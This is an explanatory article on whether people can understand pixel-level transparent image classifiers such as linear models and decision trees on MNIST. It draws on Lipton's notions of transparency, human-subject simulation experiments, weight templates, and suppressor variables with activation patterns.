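# Whether image classifiers that are fully visible at the pixel level can be understood by people

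## What does it mean for an image classifier to be transparent?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which have so many parameters that a person learns very little by reading them. Some simpler classifiers are transparent at the pixel level, which means that anyone can inspect every input, parameter and operation, and that the inputs are raw pixel values, with no earlier processing that a reader would have to take on trust. Whether people can understand such a classifier depends on what "understand" means. It could mean running the model by hand, reading its parts, predicting its output, or grasping why it sorts images as it does, and a person might be able to do one of these without the others.

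A handwritten 3 makes a convenient example. The standard source of such images is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe how they built it from two older American collections, one of census employees' handwriting and one of high-school students'. They scaled each digit to fit a box 20 pixels square, then placed it in a grid of 28 by 28 so that its centre of mass fell in the middle. The result is a list of 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255, stored row by row, where 0 means white paper and 255 means black ink. (Software often displays the images the other way round, as white digits on black, so people who speak of a "brighter" pixel usually mean one with a higher stored number, and on the original paper that was a darker one.)

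The list for a typical 3 starts with a long run of zeros because the top rows are blank. Counting from 0, pixel 406 is in row 14 and column 14, just off the centre of the grid. The pixel directly below it is number 434, 28 places later in the list.

A linear classifier turns this list into ten scores, one for each digit. Each class k has its own 784 weights and one extra number, the bias, and the score is

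score of class k = w·x + b = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₃x₇₈₃ + b

where x₀ to x₇₈₃ are the pixel values and the weights w and the bias b belong to class k. The program multiplies every pixel by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and outputs the class with the highest score. The whole model consists of 7,840 weights and ten biases. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, work through a miniature case with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a bias of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The same steps give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship's bias of −1.2), and the output is "dog".

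A decision tree classifies an image through a chain of questions of the form "is pixel j brighter than t?" A tree for digits might first test whether pixel 406 exceeds 100. Most zeros are blank there, so they go down the "no" branch, while a 1 whose stroke runs through the middle goes down the "yes" branch. Each branch leads to another question about a pixel, until the path reaches an end point, called a leaf, whose class label is the output. The tree does no multiplication or addition. It consists of pixel numbers, thresholds, branches and labels, and a person can inspect all of them.

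### Lipton's three notions

Much of the vocabulary for discussing such models comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016; journal version 2018), he criticized researchers for calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He objected in particular to the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

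Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is an account, produced after training, of a prediction, such as a map of the pixels that mattered. He concedes that the distinction is not absolute, and the two overlap in a linear classifier. A common map for neural networks shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. For a linear classifier's score, the same procedure returns the weights for that class for every image, so the map also describes how the model works.

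Lipton divides transparency into three levels: simulatability, which applies to the whole model; decomposability, which applies to its parts; and algorithmic transparency, which applies to the training procedure.

Simulatability is the strictest of these. A person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once, and to work through every calculation from an input and the parameters in reasonable time. This fits the widespread view that a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, is easier to interpret than a dense one over the same inputs. But Lipton notes that a large model may need little work for each prediction, and he suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one concerning the model's size and the other the work needed for a prediction. His example is decision trees. A full tree twelve questions deep contains 4,095 questions, but any one image meets only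 twelve of them. Someone who follows that path has done the whole computation for that image but learned nothing about the other 4,083 questions, which are used for other images. A dense linear classifier, by contrast, uses every weight of every class for every prediction. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it, and nobody can hold 7,850 numbers in mind at once.

Lipton grants that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough for the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude, so some models will exceed any limit people might set. He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, or a tree with enough levels, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with two inputs, three intermediate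 units and one output has 13 parameters, while the linear digit classifier has 7,850. This argument is about size, so it gives no reason to think that small trees or sparse linear models are harder to follow than people had supposed.

Decomposability requires less understanding of the whole model and more of each part. Every input, parameter and calculation should have its own intuitive explanation. Lipton gives the example of a node in a medical decision tree that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. He says the weights of a linear model could likewise be described as strengths of association between each feature and the label, but he warns against accepting this blindly, because a weight depends on which other features the model includes. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also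 includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. In a classifier that works on pixels, the calculations are easy to explain intuitively, since everyone is familiar with multiplying, adding and comparing two numbers. It is harder to settle whether the inputs and parameters are too.

Algorithmic transparency concerns only the training procedure, so a person can assess it without looking at the weights or thresholds that training produces. With linear models, Lipton writes, we understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes as the weights change) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. The proof requires suitable conditions on the training objective, but it does not depend on the number of inputs, so it applies to a classifier with 784 pixels as well as one with four features. Lipton offers no comparable assurance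 for modern deep learning, and he does not discuss trees under this heading. A tree is usually grown by choosing the single question that best separates the classes, then repeating on each side. This procedure is simple to state, but choosing the best question at every step does not guarantee the best tree.

A model can be transparent in any of these senses and still rely on the wrong things. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball, and it would do well even on held-out images from the same source. A rule this short is about as transparent as a classifier can get, and its transparency is useful because a reader can spot the mistake, which they might miss if they had to go through 7,850 numbers.

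### Running a model and predicting it

Lipton's simulatability is about carrying out a calculation, but later work mostly uses the word to mean predicting what a model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They test this in two ways. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output for it and an explanation of that output, and must predict what the model will do with an altered version of the input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines the term as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations, and notes that an explainability programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had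 used a similar definition.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Proto-lm* (2023), a paper on text classifiers, defines simulatability as a person's capacity to replicate a model's decision-making process, but it measures the percentage of outputs that human annotators matched. It credits its definition to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) cites the same paper for the view that simulatability measures how well people can predict outputs.

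Separate names help avoid confusion. Hand simulation means computing the model's output for one input by carrying out its steps. Forward prediction means predicting the model's output on a new image without carrying out those steps. Hase and Bansal's "forward simulation" is forward prediction in this sense.

A person can have either ability without the other. Given the weights, the pixel values and a calculator, a patient reader can work out the classifier's output for any digit, including one it gets wrong. But the same reader may be no better than before at predicting the output for the next image at a glance. Someone can also predict outputs well by knowing digits, without knowing anything about the model. LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12.0 percent for a linear classifier on unprocessed MNIST images. A person who simply named the digit the writer intended would therefore predict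 that classifier's output on 88 percent of the test images, and would be wrong only on the images the classifier gets wrong.

Counterfactual questions fall between the two, because for these models a person can sometimes work out the exact answer with little arithmetic. If one pixel of an image changes by 50, each class score in a linear classifier changes by 50 times that class's weight for the pixel, and a person who already has the ten scores can update them in a few minutes. In a decision tree, the change matters only if the path for that image includes a question about that pixel and the new value falls on the other side of the threshold. A larger edit, such as closing the open side of a 3 to make an 8, changes dozens of pixels at once, so updating the linear model's scores takes much more arithmetic. Anyone who answers without redoing the sums is making a forward prediction.

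Evidence about hand simulation should therefore not count as evidence about forward prediction, or vice versa. A long calculation is a reason to doubt that people can simulate a classifier by hand, but they might still learn to anticipate its results. Similarly, poor guesses in an experiment are evidence against forward prediction, even though the participants might have been able to execute every step. Executing every step may not require much understanding, either. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that an explanation consisting of a copy of the model's weights would allow "perfect simulation but minimal model comprehension". Readers of a pixel-level transparent classifier are in the same position, since they have a copy of its weights or its tree.

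### Two ways for an input to be meaningful

Lipton's conclusion about linear and deep models depends on their inputs. He considers it uncontroversial that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. But they lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and they lose decomposability when those inputs are heavily engineered, which is often necessary for a linear model to compete on accuracy. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs, so, Lipton writes, "if nothing else, the features are intuitively meaningful". Choosing between the two kinds of model therefore often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

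A linear classifier over pixels avoids that trade by combining simple training with raw inputs, but it is less accurate. Its error rate is 12.0 percent, compared with 0.95 percent for LeNet-5, an early deep network, in the list that LeCun and colleagues keep. By the remark just quoted, its inputs should at least be meaningful. Yet decomposability, as defined in the same paper, requires each input to be individually interpretable. It is hard to say what pixel 406 means by itself, so it is unclear whether a pixel counts as a meaningful input.

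Whether pixels are meaningful inputs depends on which of two senses of "meaningful" is used. In the first sense, an input is meaningful if a person knows what quantity it records. Pixels meet this standard. The textbook *Introduction to Deep Learning* describes an image as an array of light intensities, and a pixel as the smallest portion of it that the computer can resolve. A value of 200 at pixel 406 means a good deal of ink close to the middle of the grid, which people can understand without training. In the second sense, an input is meaningful if it has a fixed relation to the class, so that its value tells a person something about the answer in every case. Blood pressure is meaningful in both senses, because a doctor can read it off a gauge and high pressure means much the same for a patient's health whichever clinic took the reading.

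A pixel has no fixed relation of that kind. Ink at pixel 406 could belong to a 1, a 3 or an 8, and if the digit were one column further to the right, the same part of the stroke would land on pixel 407. Li and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of image classification, noting that every pixel changes when the camera moves. One of their slides shows a photograph beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, even though the shifted copy looks the same to a viewer.

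Any relation between pixel 406 and the digit 3 in MNIST depends a lot on how people prepared the data. They centred each digit by its centre of mass. LeCun and colleagues mention that some methods, particularly those that compare images with templates, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their bounding box instead. Nobody would notice this change by eye, but it would move ink from some pixels to others throughout the dataset, and the weights that fit one version would not quite fit the other.

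If someone shuffled the 784 pixel positions by the same rule in every image, and rearranged the weights and the pixel numbers in the tree to match, both classifiers would return the same outputs as before, because neither formula refers to which pixels are neighbours. A person looking at the shuffled images would see only scattered dots. People recognise a 3 from the arrangement of ink across many pixels, so a single pixel tells them little, but these models process the pixels as separate numbers.

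Lipton's remarks no longer conflict once the two senses are separated, though he does not separate them himself. He disqualifies "highly engineered or anonymous" inputs, which fail as measurements because the reader of the model cannot tell what the number stands for. Pixels are neither engineered nor anonymous, so they meet his demand in the same sense in which he calls raw features intuitively meaningful. They fall short in the other sense, on which his blood-pressure example implicitly depends. A reader knows exactly what the computer checks in both "pixel 406 above 100" and "diastolic pressure over 150", but can see a reason for the check only in the medical case.

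The inputs and calculations of a pixel classifier can therefore meet the test of decomposability even though its parameters may not. If pixel 406 has a positive weight for the class 3, ink there raises the score for 3. This doesn't establish that ink there is a sign of a 3 because, as in Lipton's flu example, the weight might have been negative if the model had included a different set of neighbouring pixels.

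## Can a person run a pixel classifier by hand?

A person can run a classifier by hand without knowing what its weights mean. They multiply, add and compare, and the only obstacles are the length of the job and the mistakes they make. For each class, a linear classifier needs one multiplication per pixel value and the same number of additions, including the one for the bias. MNIST has 784 pixel values and ten classes, so classifying an image takes 7,840 multiplications, 7,840 additions and nine comparisons to find the highest score.

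Colour images need more work because they store three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). The times below allow ten seconds for a person with a calculator to look up a pixel value and a weight, multiply them and add the product to a running total. Ten seconds is a guess, but halving it would not change the conclusion much.

| Images | Classes | Weights | Time for one image | Weights left if 80% go | Time for one image |
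|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 10 | 7,840 | 22 hours | 1,568 | 4.4 hours |
| 32 by 32, colour | 10 | 30,720 | 85 hours | 6,144 | 17 hours |
| 224 by 224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528,000 | 48 years | 30,105,600 | 9.5 years |

Removing 80 percent of the weights is realistic for handwritten digits. The usual method is to add a penalty during training that grows with the size of each weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, an example from the scikit-learn programming library, applies such a penalty to 5,000 training images. It sets 80.33 percent of the weights to zero, leaving 1,542, and classifies 82 percent of the test images correctly. Another edition of the page reports 74.57 percent, leaving 1,994 weights, so the share removed depends on the details of training. The page describes the sparse weights as "more easily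 interpretable", and they are quicker to use, but a person would still need more than four hours to classify a single digit.

Blank paper saves work too. Every MNIST digit fits inside a box 20 pixels square, so at most 400 of the 784 pixels contain ink, and the reader can skip the others because any weight times zero is zero. That cuts the dense classifier to 4,000 multiplications or fewer, about 11 hours. The two savings partly overlap, since a pixel that is blank in every training image gives the training procedure no reason to keep a weight there. (The scikit-learn example rescales the pixels first, but a reader can fold the rescaling into the weights and biases, and the zero weights stay zero.)

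A small neural network takes about as many operations to run as the linear classifier. In a network with ten hidden units, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, replaces a negative result with zero and passes the result to the ten class scores. This network needs 7,840 weights for the hidden units and 100 for the scores, and the total of 7,940 is 1.3 percent more than the linear model's. With five hidden units the total drops to 3,970, about half the linear model's. By this measure the five-unit network is easier to run by hand than the linear model, as Lipton's argument about size would suggest. Each sum in the linear model is the score for a known digit, while a hidden unit's sum doesn't correspond to any particular digit. The count ignores this difference, but a person doesn't need to know what a sum represents to compute the output correctly.

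### An experiment with worksheets

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can run models themselves, which operation counts don't measure. They asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model. They recruited the participants online, required at least a high-school education and paid each person $3.50. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said afterwards that they had fully tried.

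Every participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score to a number between 0 and 1, and in this study 0.5 or more meant "yes". The tree appeared as a flow chart, and the logistic regression as a worksheet with a blank for each product and for the total. The neural network used the same kind of worksheet, with one page per layer. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two such layers.

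Slack and colleagues made up four non-image datasets with two, three or five inputs, labelled only with letters, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The datasets were simple enough for every model to classify perfectly.

Participants first simulated the model by hand, computing its answer for one input. They then had to give its answer for the same input with one value changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no new blanks to fill in. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", so guessing would get each question right 50 percent of the time and both right 25 percent of the time.

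| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

On the original input, participants beat chance with all three models. They did clearly better with trees than with the other two, but the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues suggest the similar worksheets may explain this. On the changed input, answers about the network were no better than chance.

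The scores for the two models that need arithmetic are low, given that guessing earns 50 percent. If everyone who failed to do the calculation properly guessed at random, a score of 64 percent on the linear model would mean that about 27 percent of participants did it properly. The same estimate is 54 percent for trees and 20 percent for networks. These figures are rough, because someone who gets one product wrong can still end up on the correct side of 0.5. But they suggest that most participants could not reliably run a linear model with five inputs or fewer, even with every step laid out for them.

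Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. People took longer on models with more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or networks. The researchers had planned to include a dataset with ten inputs but dropped it after pilot studies because participants were taking so long.

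Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which Slack and colleagues take as a possible sign that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. The dense digit classifier needs more than 150 times as many. However, the researchers note that only the networks reached 100 operations in this experiment, so the difficulty might come from networks rather than the number of steps. They add that some participants may not have understood the arithmetic tasks, and that results from made-up data may not carry over to a real subject area. A survey fault also lost the answers for two of the eight inputs to one of the trees.

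They treat success on these tasks as a minimum requirement for interpretability, so a model that people can run might still fail a more demanding test.

### Two weights or eight

Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model, while *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used only linear models. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

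The two-feature model was simple enough for mental arithmetic. It multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the floor area in square feet by $1,000, added the results and subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added six weights, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

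Participants had to say what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the weights could either do the sum, which is hand simulation, or estimate it. The others had seen only the model's output for ten earlier apartments, so they were making forward predictions.

The first experiment had four groups of about 250 people each. The group that saw two weights came closest to the model's output, by a wide margin over the other three groups combined (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). The group that saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than the people who saw no weights and could only guess from examples. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same two results.

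Seeing every weight therefore helped people when there were two and hindered them when there were eight. Only after seeing the data did the researchers make the comparison that put the eight-weight group last, which weakens it somewhat, though it held in both experiments. They think the extra numbers overloaded people, and that the eight-feature model's negative weight on the total number of rooms, which compensated for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, may also have confused them. Eight products are about 1 percent of what a dense classifier needs to compute the score for a single digit.

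The experiments also tested whether seeing the weights helps people catch the model's mistakes. The model gives bathrooms a large weight, so it predicted a price of about $1.5 million for a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it reappeared only among people who were not warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment's details. People can therefore reproduce a model's output well and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

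### One path and the whole tree

Decision trees came out best in Slack and colleagues' experiment, and their way of counting shows why a tree over pixels might remain easy to run. They count three operations at each branch: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and comparing the value with the threshold. The leaf adds one more fetch and one more check, so

operations = 3 × depth + 2

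where depth is the number of questions on the path. A path with 5 questions takes 17 operations and a path with 10 takes 32. By the same rule, a path with 20 takes 62, which is still below the level at which participants failed on networks. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. A path of 20 questions takes 62 operations whether the image has 784 values or 150,528, although finding the right value on the page takes longer in a bigger image. At ten seconds a question, a person would finish the path in less than four minutes.

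The person has to get every question right, because one wrong answer leads to a part of the tree that doesn't apply to the image. Someone who misreads 1 percent of the questions would follow a path of 5 questions correctly 95 percent of the time, and a path of 20 correctly 82 percent of the time. With a linear classifier, the same person would get about 78 of the 7,840 products wrong, but many of those errors would be too small to change which score is highest.

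Following a path also requires very little memory, because the reader only needs to remember the current question. Holding the whole tree in mind requires much more. *Tree in Tree* (2021), a paper on a rival kind of model, reports that a tree with 1,000 questions, grown by a standard method called CART, used an average of 12.3 of them for each prediction. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) gives the number of boxes in a drawing of a tree as twice the number of leaves, minus one. A tree with 1,000 questions has 1,001 leaves, so its drawing has 2,001 boxes.

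A tree trained on MNIST can contain at most 59,999 questions, because each leaf must hold at least one of the 60,000 training images. That is far fewer than the 1,048,575 questions in a tree with 20 on every path, but still far too many for anyone to remember.

Pixel trees can be much smaller if each question combines many pixels. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) cites two trees trained on MNIST pixels, one with 75 boxes and an error rate of 5.69 percent, and one with 33 boxes and an error rate of around 10 percent. By the formula above, the smaller tree has only 16 questions, and its longest path has seven, so a reader could see the whole tree on one page. But each question in these oblique trees asks whether a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold. Each sum can take up to 784 multiplications, so the longest path could take up to 5,488, although weights of zero reduce the number.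 *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) also describes oblique trees as more compact but with more complicated nodes. A small tree can therefore require nearly as much arithmetic as a linear classifier, whereas a huge tree of single-pixel questions requires none.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) find it hard to imagine that anyone would find a decision tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, but they say it is unclear whether designers should first reduce the number of nodes or the length of the paths. Their experiments used sets of written rules, which have no paths. A reader has to search the list for the rule that applies, so the length of the whole list can matter even for one prediction.

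The rules recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and excluded all but 367, mainly for failing practice questions. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a supplied one, or say whether a change to the input would alter the answer.

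Each extra line added roughly one second to the response time, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept that the rules defined and reused added about six seconds, which was significant in both. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and believe that they dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Accuracy had been much lower in pilot studies with time pressure. This may partly explain why Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell with longer tree paths, while Lage and colleagues did not. The two groups also selected their participants differently, and anyone who found the rules too hard had probably failed the practice questions.

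People took longest and made the most errors on questions about a changed input, probably because they first worked out the original answer and then the new one. For a pixel tree, the extra work is often small, because only a change to a pixel tested on the original path can affect the answer, and the reader can start again from the tree's question about that pixel.

### From a few inputs to 784

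All of these experiments used far fewer inputs than an image has. Slack and colleagues used at most five inputs, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues eight, and Lage and colleagues ten lines of rules. Applying their results to a classifier with hundreds or thousands of pixels is extrapolation, and Lage and colleagues leave open what happens when the input becomes very large.

The extrapolation is safer for linear classifiers than for trees. A dense linear classifier needs more products with every added pixel, and people who struggle with five products will not do better with 7,840. But the experiments cannot show that running one by hand is impossible. The participants were paid a few dollars for a short task, and someone with a week, a calculator and a way of checking each product could finish classifying a digit. Lipton left open whether a week counts as "reasonable time."

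With trees, the number of pixels matters less than the length of the path, which Slack and colleagues varied. Their participants had at most five values to choose from at each step, whereas a person with a pixel tree has to find one value among 784, twenty times, without misreading a row. Finding the values might be a minor nuisance with a well-printed grid, or it might cause most of the errors, and we can't tell which from their results.

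*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids the problem by using a decision tree based on features instead of pixels. Participants use the tree to work out what a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man will do next, following a test that Kohler and colleagues proposed in 2025. The program receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which a neural network reduces to 16 features for the tree. Participants can run the tree by hand, but they have to take the 16 values on trust, so the model is not transparent at the pixel level.

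## What do the weights of a linear pixel classifier tell a reader?

A linear classifier's weights are easier to take in together than one at a time. Because each class has one weight per pixel, software can arrange the 784 weights for a class in the image's 28 by 28 grid and colour each square by its weight, for instance blue for positive and red for negative. This picture is called the template for that class. In lecture slides from the University of Michigan, Johnson (2022) describes two ways to set up the same calculation, either stretching the image into a column of numbers or reshaping each row of weights into an image. In the four-pixel example from the Stanford slides, the weights for "dog" become a two-by-two grid, with 1.5 and 1.3 in the top row and 2.1 and 0 below.

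Templates for handwritten digits are often legible. The template for 0 tends to have a curved band of positive weights around an empty centre, and the template for 3 shows the curves of a 3. The templates are rough, but a person who knows nothing about linear classifiers could probably match many of them to the right digit.

The resemblance comes from the way the classifier computes a score. Ink on a positive weight raises the score and ink on a negative weight lowers it, so the score measures how well the ink fits the template. In symbols,

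w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) and θ is the angle between them. Among images of the same length |x|, the highest score goes to the one whose ink follows the template's positive weights in proportion and leaves the rest of the page blank. The blue part of the template for 3 is therefore a picture of what the classifier scores most highly as a 3.

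A single template has to cover every way of writing a digit. Some people put a bar through a 7 and others don't, so the weights where the bar would go are a compromise. Li and colleagues' hard cases for linear classifiers include an extreme version, in which one class forms three separate clusters and everything else belongs to the other class. No one template can fit all three clusters and exclude what lies between them.

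A template also means little without the other nine, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter. If someone added the same picture, such as a drawing of a cat, to all ten templates, all ten scores for a given image would change by the same amount and every prediction would stay the same. To see why the classifier prefers 3 to 8, a reader has to look at the template for 3 minus the template for 8.

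The template also depends on the units of the pixels. Lipton warns that weights are fragile with respect to pre-processing, and one common step is to divide each pixel by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between images. Suppose a pixel near the centre has a standard deviation of 100, a pixel near the edge has one of 5, and both get a weight of 0.2 after this rescaling. In the original units, the weights are 0.002 for the central pixel and 0.04 for the edge pixel. The same classifier therefore has one template in which the two pixels look equally important and another in which the edge pixel looks twenty times as important as the central one.

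### Shuffling the pixels

Suppose someone makes up a random rule for moving the 784 pixel positions around, applies it to every training and test image, and trains a new classifier on the shuffled images. Retraining gives the same outputs as rearranging the old classifier's weights to match. The training procedure looks for weights that give a low error, the error depends on the weights only through the scores, and

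(Pw)·(Px) = w·x

where P stands for the shuffle. Every set of weights for the original images therefore has a shuffled twin that gives the shuffled images exactly the same scores. The usual penalties on large weights make no difference, because they add up the sizes of the weights without regard to position. With an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, there is only one best set of weights, so the new classifier must be the shuffled twin of the old one. It makes the same mistakes on the same digits.

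Its template for 3, however, looks like static. The reader can inspect as much of the model as before. It still has 7,850 numbers, each with the same role in the calculation, and simulating it by hand still takes 22 hours. The proof that training reaches a unique solution also still holds. The original template was therefore legible because its layout put neighbouring pixels side by side and the viewer had years of practice with digits, not because the model was transparent at the pixel level.

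Anyone who knows the shuffling rule can reverse it and recover the template, but the rule describes how the camera or scanner arranged the pixels, and the classifier never uses it. Someone without the rule might recover much of the layout from the training images, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, though those images are also outside the model.

Most linear models are like the shuffled classifier in that their weights don't form a familiar shape. If a model's inputs are 784 laboratory measurements, for example, a reader has to interpret the weights one by one. A recognisable template in a pixel classifier can give readers the impression that they have already done this harder work.

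### A large weight on a pixel that carries no information

A reader who sees a blue square in the template for 3 will naturally take ink there as a sign of a 3, and darker blue as a stronger sign. Brain researchers often read linear classifiers this way. They train them on recordings from many electrodes, or many points in a brain scan, and treat the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this can be badly misleading. The argument uses only arithmetic, so it also applies to pixels.

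Their simplest example has two inputs. Put in terms of images, a pen stroke that marks the class adds an amount s to pixel 1, and a stain on the paper adds an amount d to both pixels:

pixel 1 = s + d
pixel 2 = d

Let s be 100 when the stroke is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the stain vary at random from sheet to sheet. One sheet has the stroke and a faint stain of 30, so its pixels are 130 and 30. Another has no stroke and a dark stain of 130, so its pixels are 130 and 130. Pixel 1 is 130 on both sheets, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 gives 100 for the first sheet and 0 for the second, which is the correct value of s, and this works for any stain.

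The best weights are therefore 1 and −1. The stroke never touches pixel 2, so someone who saw only that pixel would learn nothing about the class. Its weight is as large in magnitude as pixel 1's because subtracting it cancels the stain. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that hide part of the subject could have this effect in photographs. MNIST has clean white backgrounds, but a thick pen darkens many pixels whatever the digit, and a classifier might perform better by correcting for that.

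The suppressor's weight can be much larger than the informative pixel's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the weights for the general case, where the noise may affect the two pixels by different amounts. The less the noise affects the suppressor, the larger the suppressor's weight. If the stain adds ten times as much to pixel 1 as to pixel 2, the classifier has to subtract ten times pixel 2 to cancel it, so the weights are 1 and −10.

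Nor does the sign of a weight reliably give the direction of the association. Suppose the stroke also adds half its strength to pixel 2, which then equals 0.5s + d. The weights 2 and −2 recover the stroke exactly:

2(s + d) − 2(0.5s + d) = s

Ink at pixel 2 now makes the stroke more likely, but the pixel's weight is negative. Someone reading the template pixel by pixel would conclude that ink there counts against the class.

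Another example from Haufe and colleagues uses randomly scattered data instead of an exact sum. The two classes have different averages on input 1 and the same average on input 2, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. In their sample, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for input 1 and 0.04 for input 2. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving input 2 twice the weight of input 1, with the same sign.

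How large such weights get depends on how much noise the pixels share. In a similar example by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, the suppressor's weight divided by the informative pixel's weight is

−c × (noise in pixel 1 / noise in pixel 2)

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two pixels and each noise level is a standard deviation. If the levels are equal and c is 0.1, the suppressor gets only a tenth of the other weight, which a reader could safely overlook. If c is 0.9, it gets nine tenths. Since neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, high values of c are plausible in images.

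Pure suppressors are probably uncommon in MNIST, because most pixels that ever contain ink contain more of it for some digits than for others. A more typical weight partly responds to the digit and partly corrects for something else. Haufe and colleagues made the same point about brain recordings in their earlier paper: a classifier's weights have to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at once, and nobody can separate the two effects by looking at the weights.

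### From weights to patterns

The same paper offers a remedy. A classifier computes a score from the pixels, and the remedy is to describe the pixels in terms of the score:

x = aŝ + ε

Here x is the list of pixel values and ŝ is the score w·x, both measured as differences from their averages. The list a, called the activation pattern, has one number for each pixel. The remainder ε is the part of x that the score does not explain, and it only has to be uncorrelated with the score.

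The pattern follows in two steps. Multiply both sides by ŝ and average over many images. The term with ε disappears because of the condition, which leaves

average of xŝ = a × average of ŝ²

The left side is the covariance of each pixel with the score, that is, how far the two vary together. Because the score is itself a weighted sum of the pixels, this equals Σw, where Σ is the table of covariances between every pair of pixels. The average of ŝ² is the variance of the score. Dividing by it gives

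a = Σw / variance of ŝ

Each entry has a plain meaning. It is the average difference in that pixel between images whose scores differ by one.

In the stained paper example, let S be the variance of the stroke and D the variance of the stain, and assume the two vary independently. Pixel 1 then has variance S + D, pixel 2 has variance D, and their covariance is D because they share only the stain. With weights 1 and −1, the first entry of Σw is (S + D) − D = S and the second is D − D = 0. The score equals the stroke, so its variance is S. Dividing Σw by S gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly assigns the stroke to pixel 1 alone. In the example with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, the pattern is also proportional to (1, 0).

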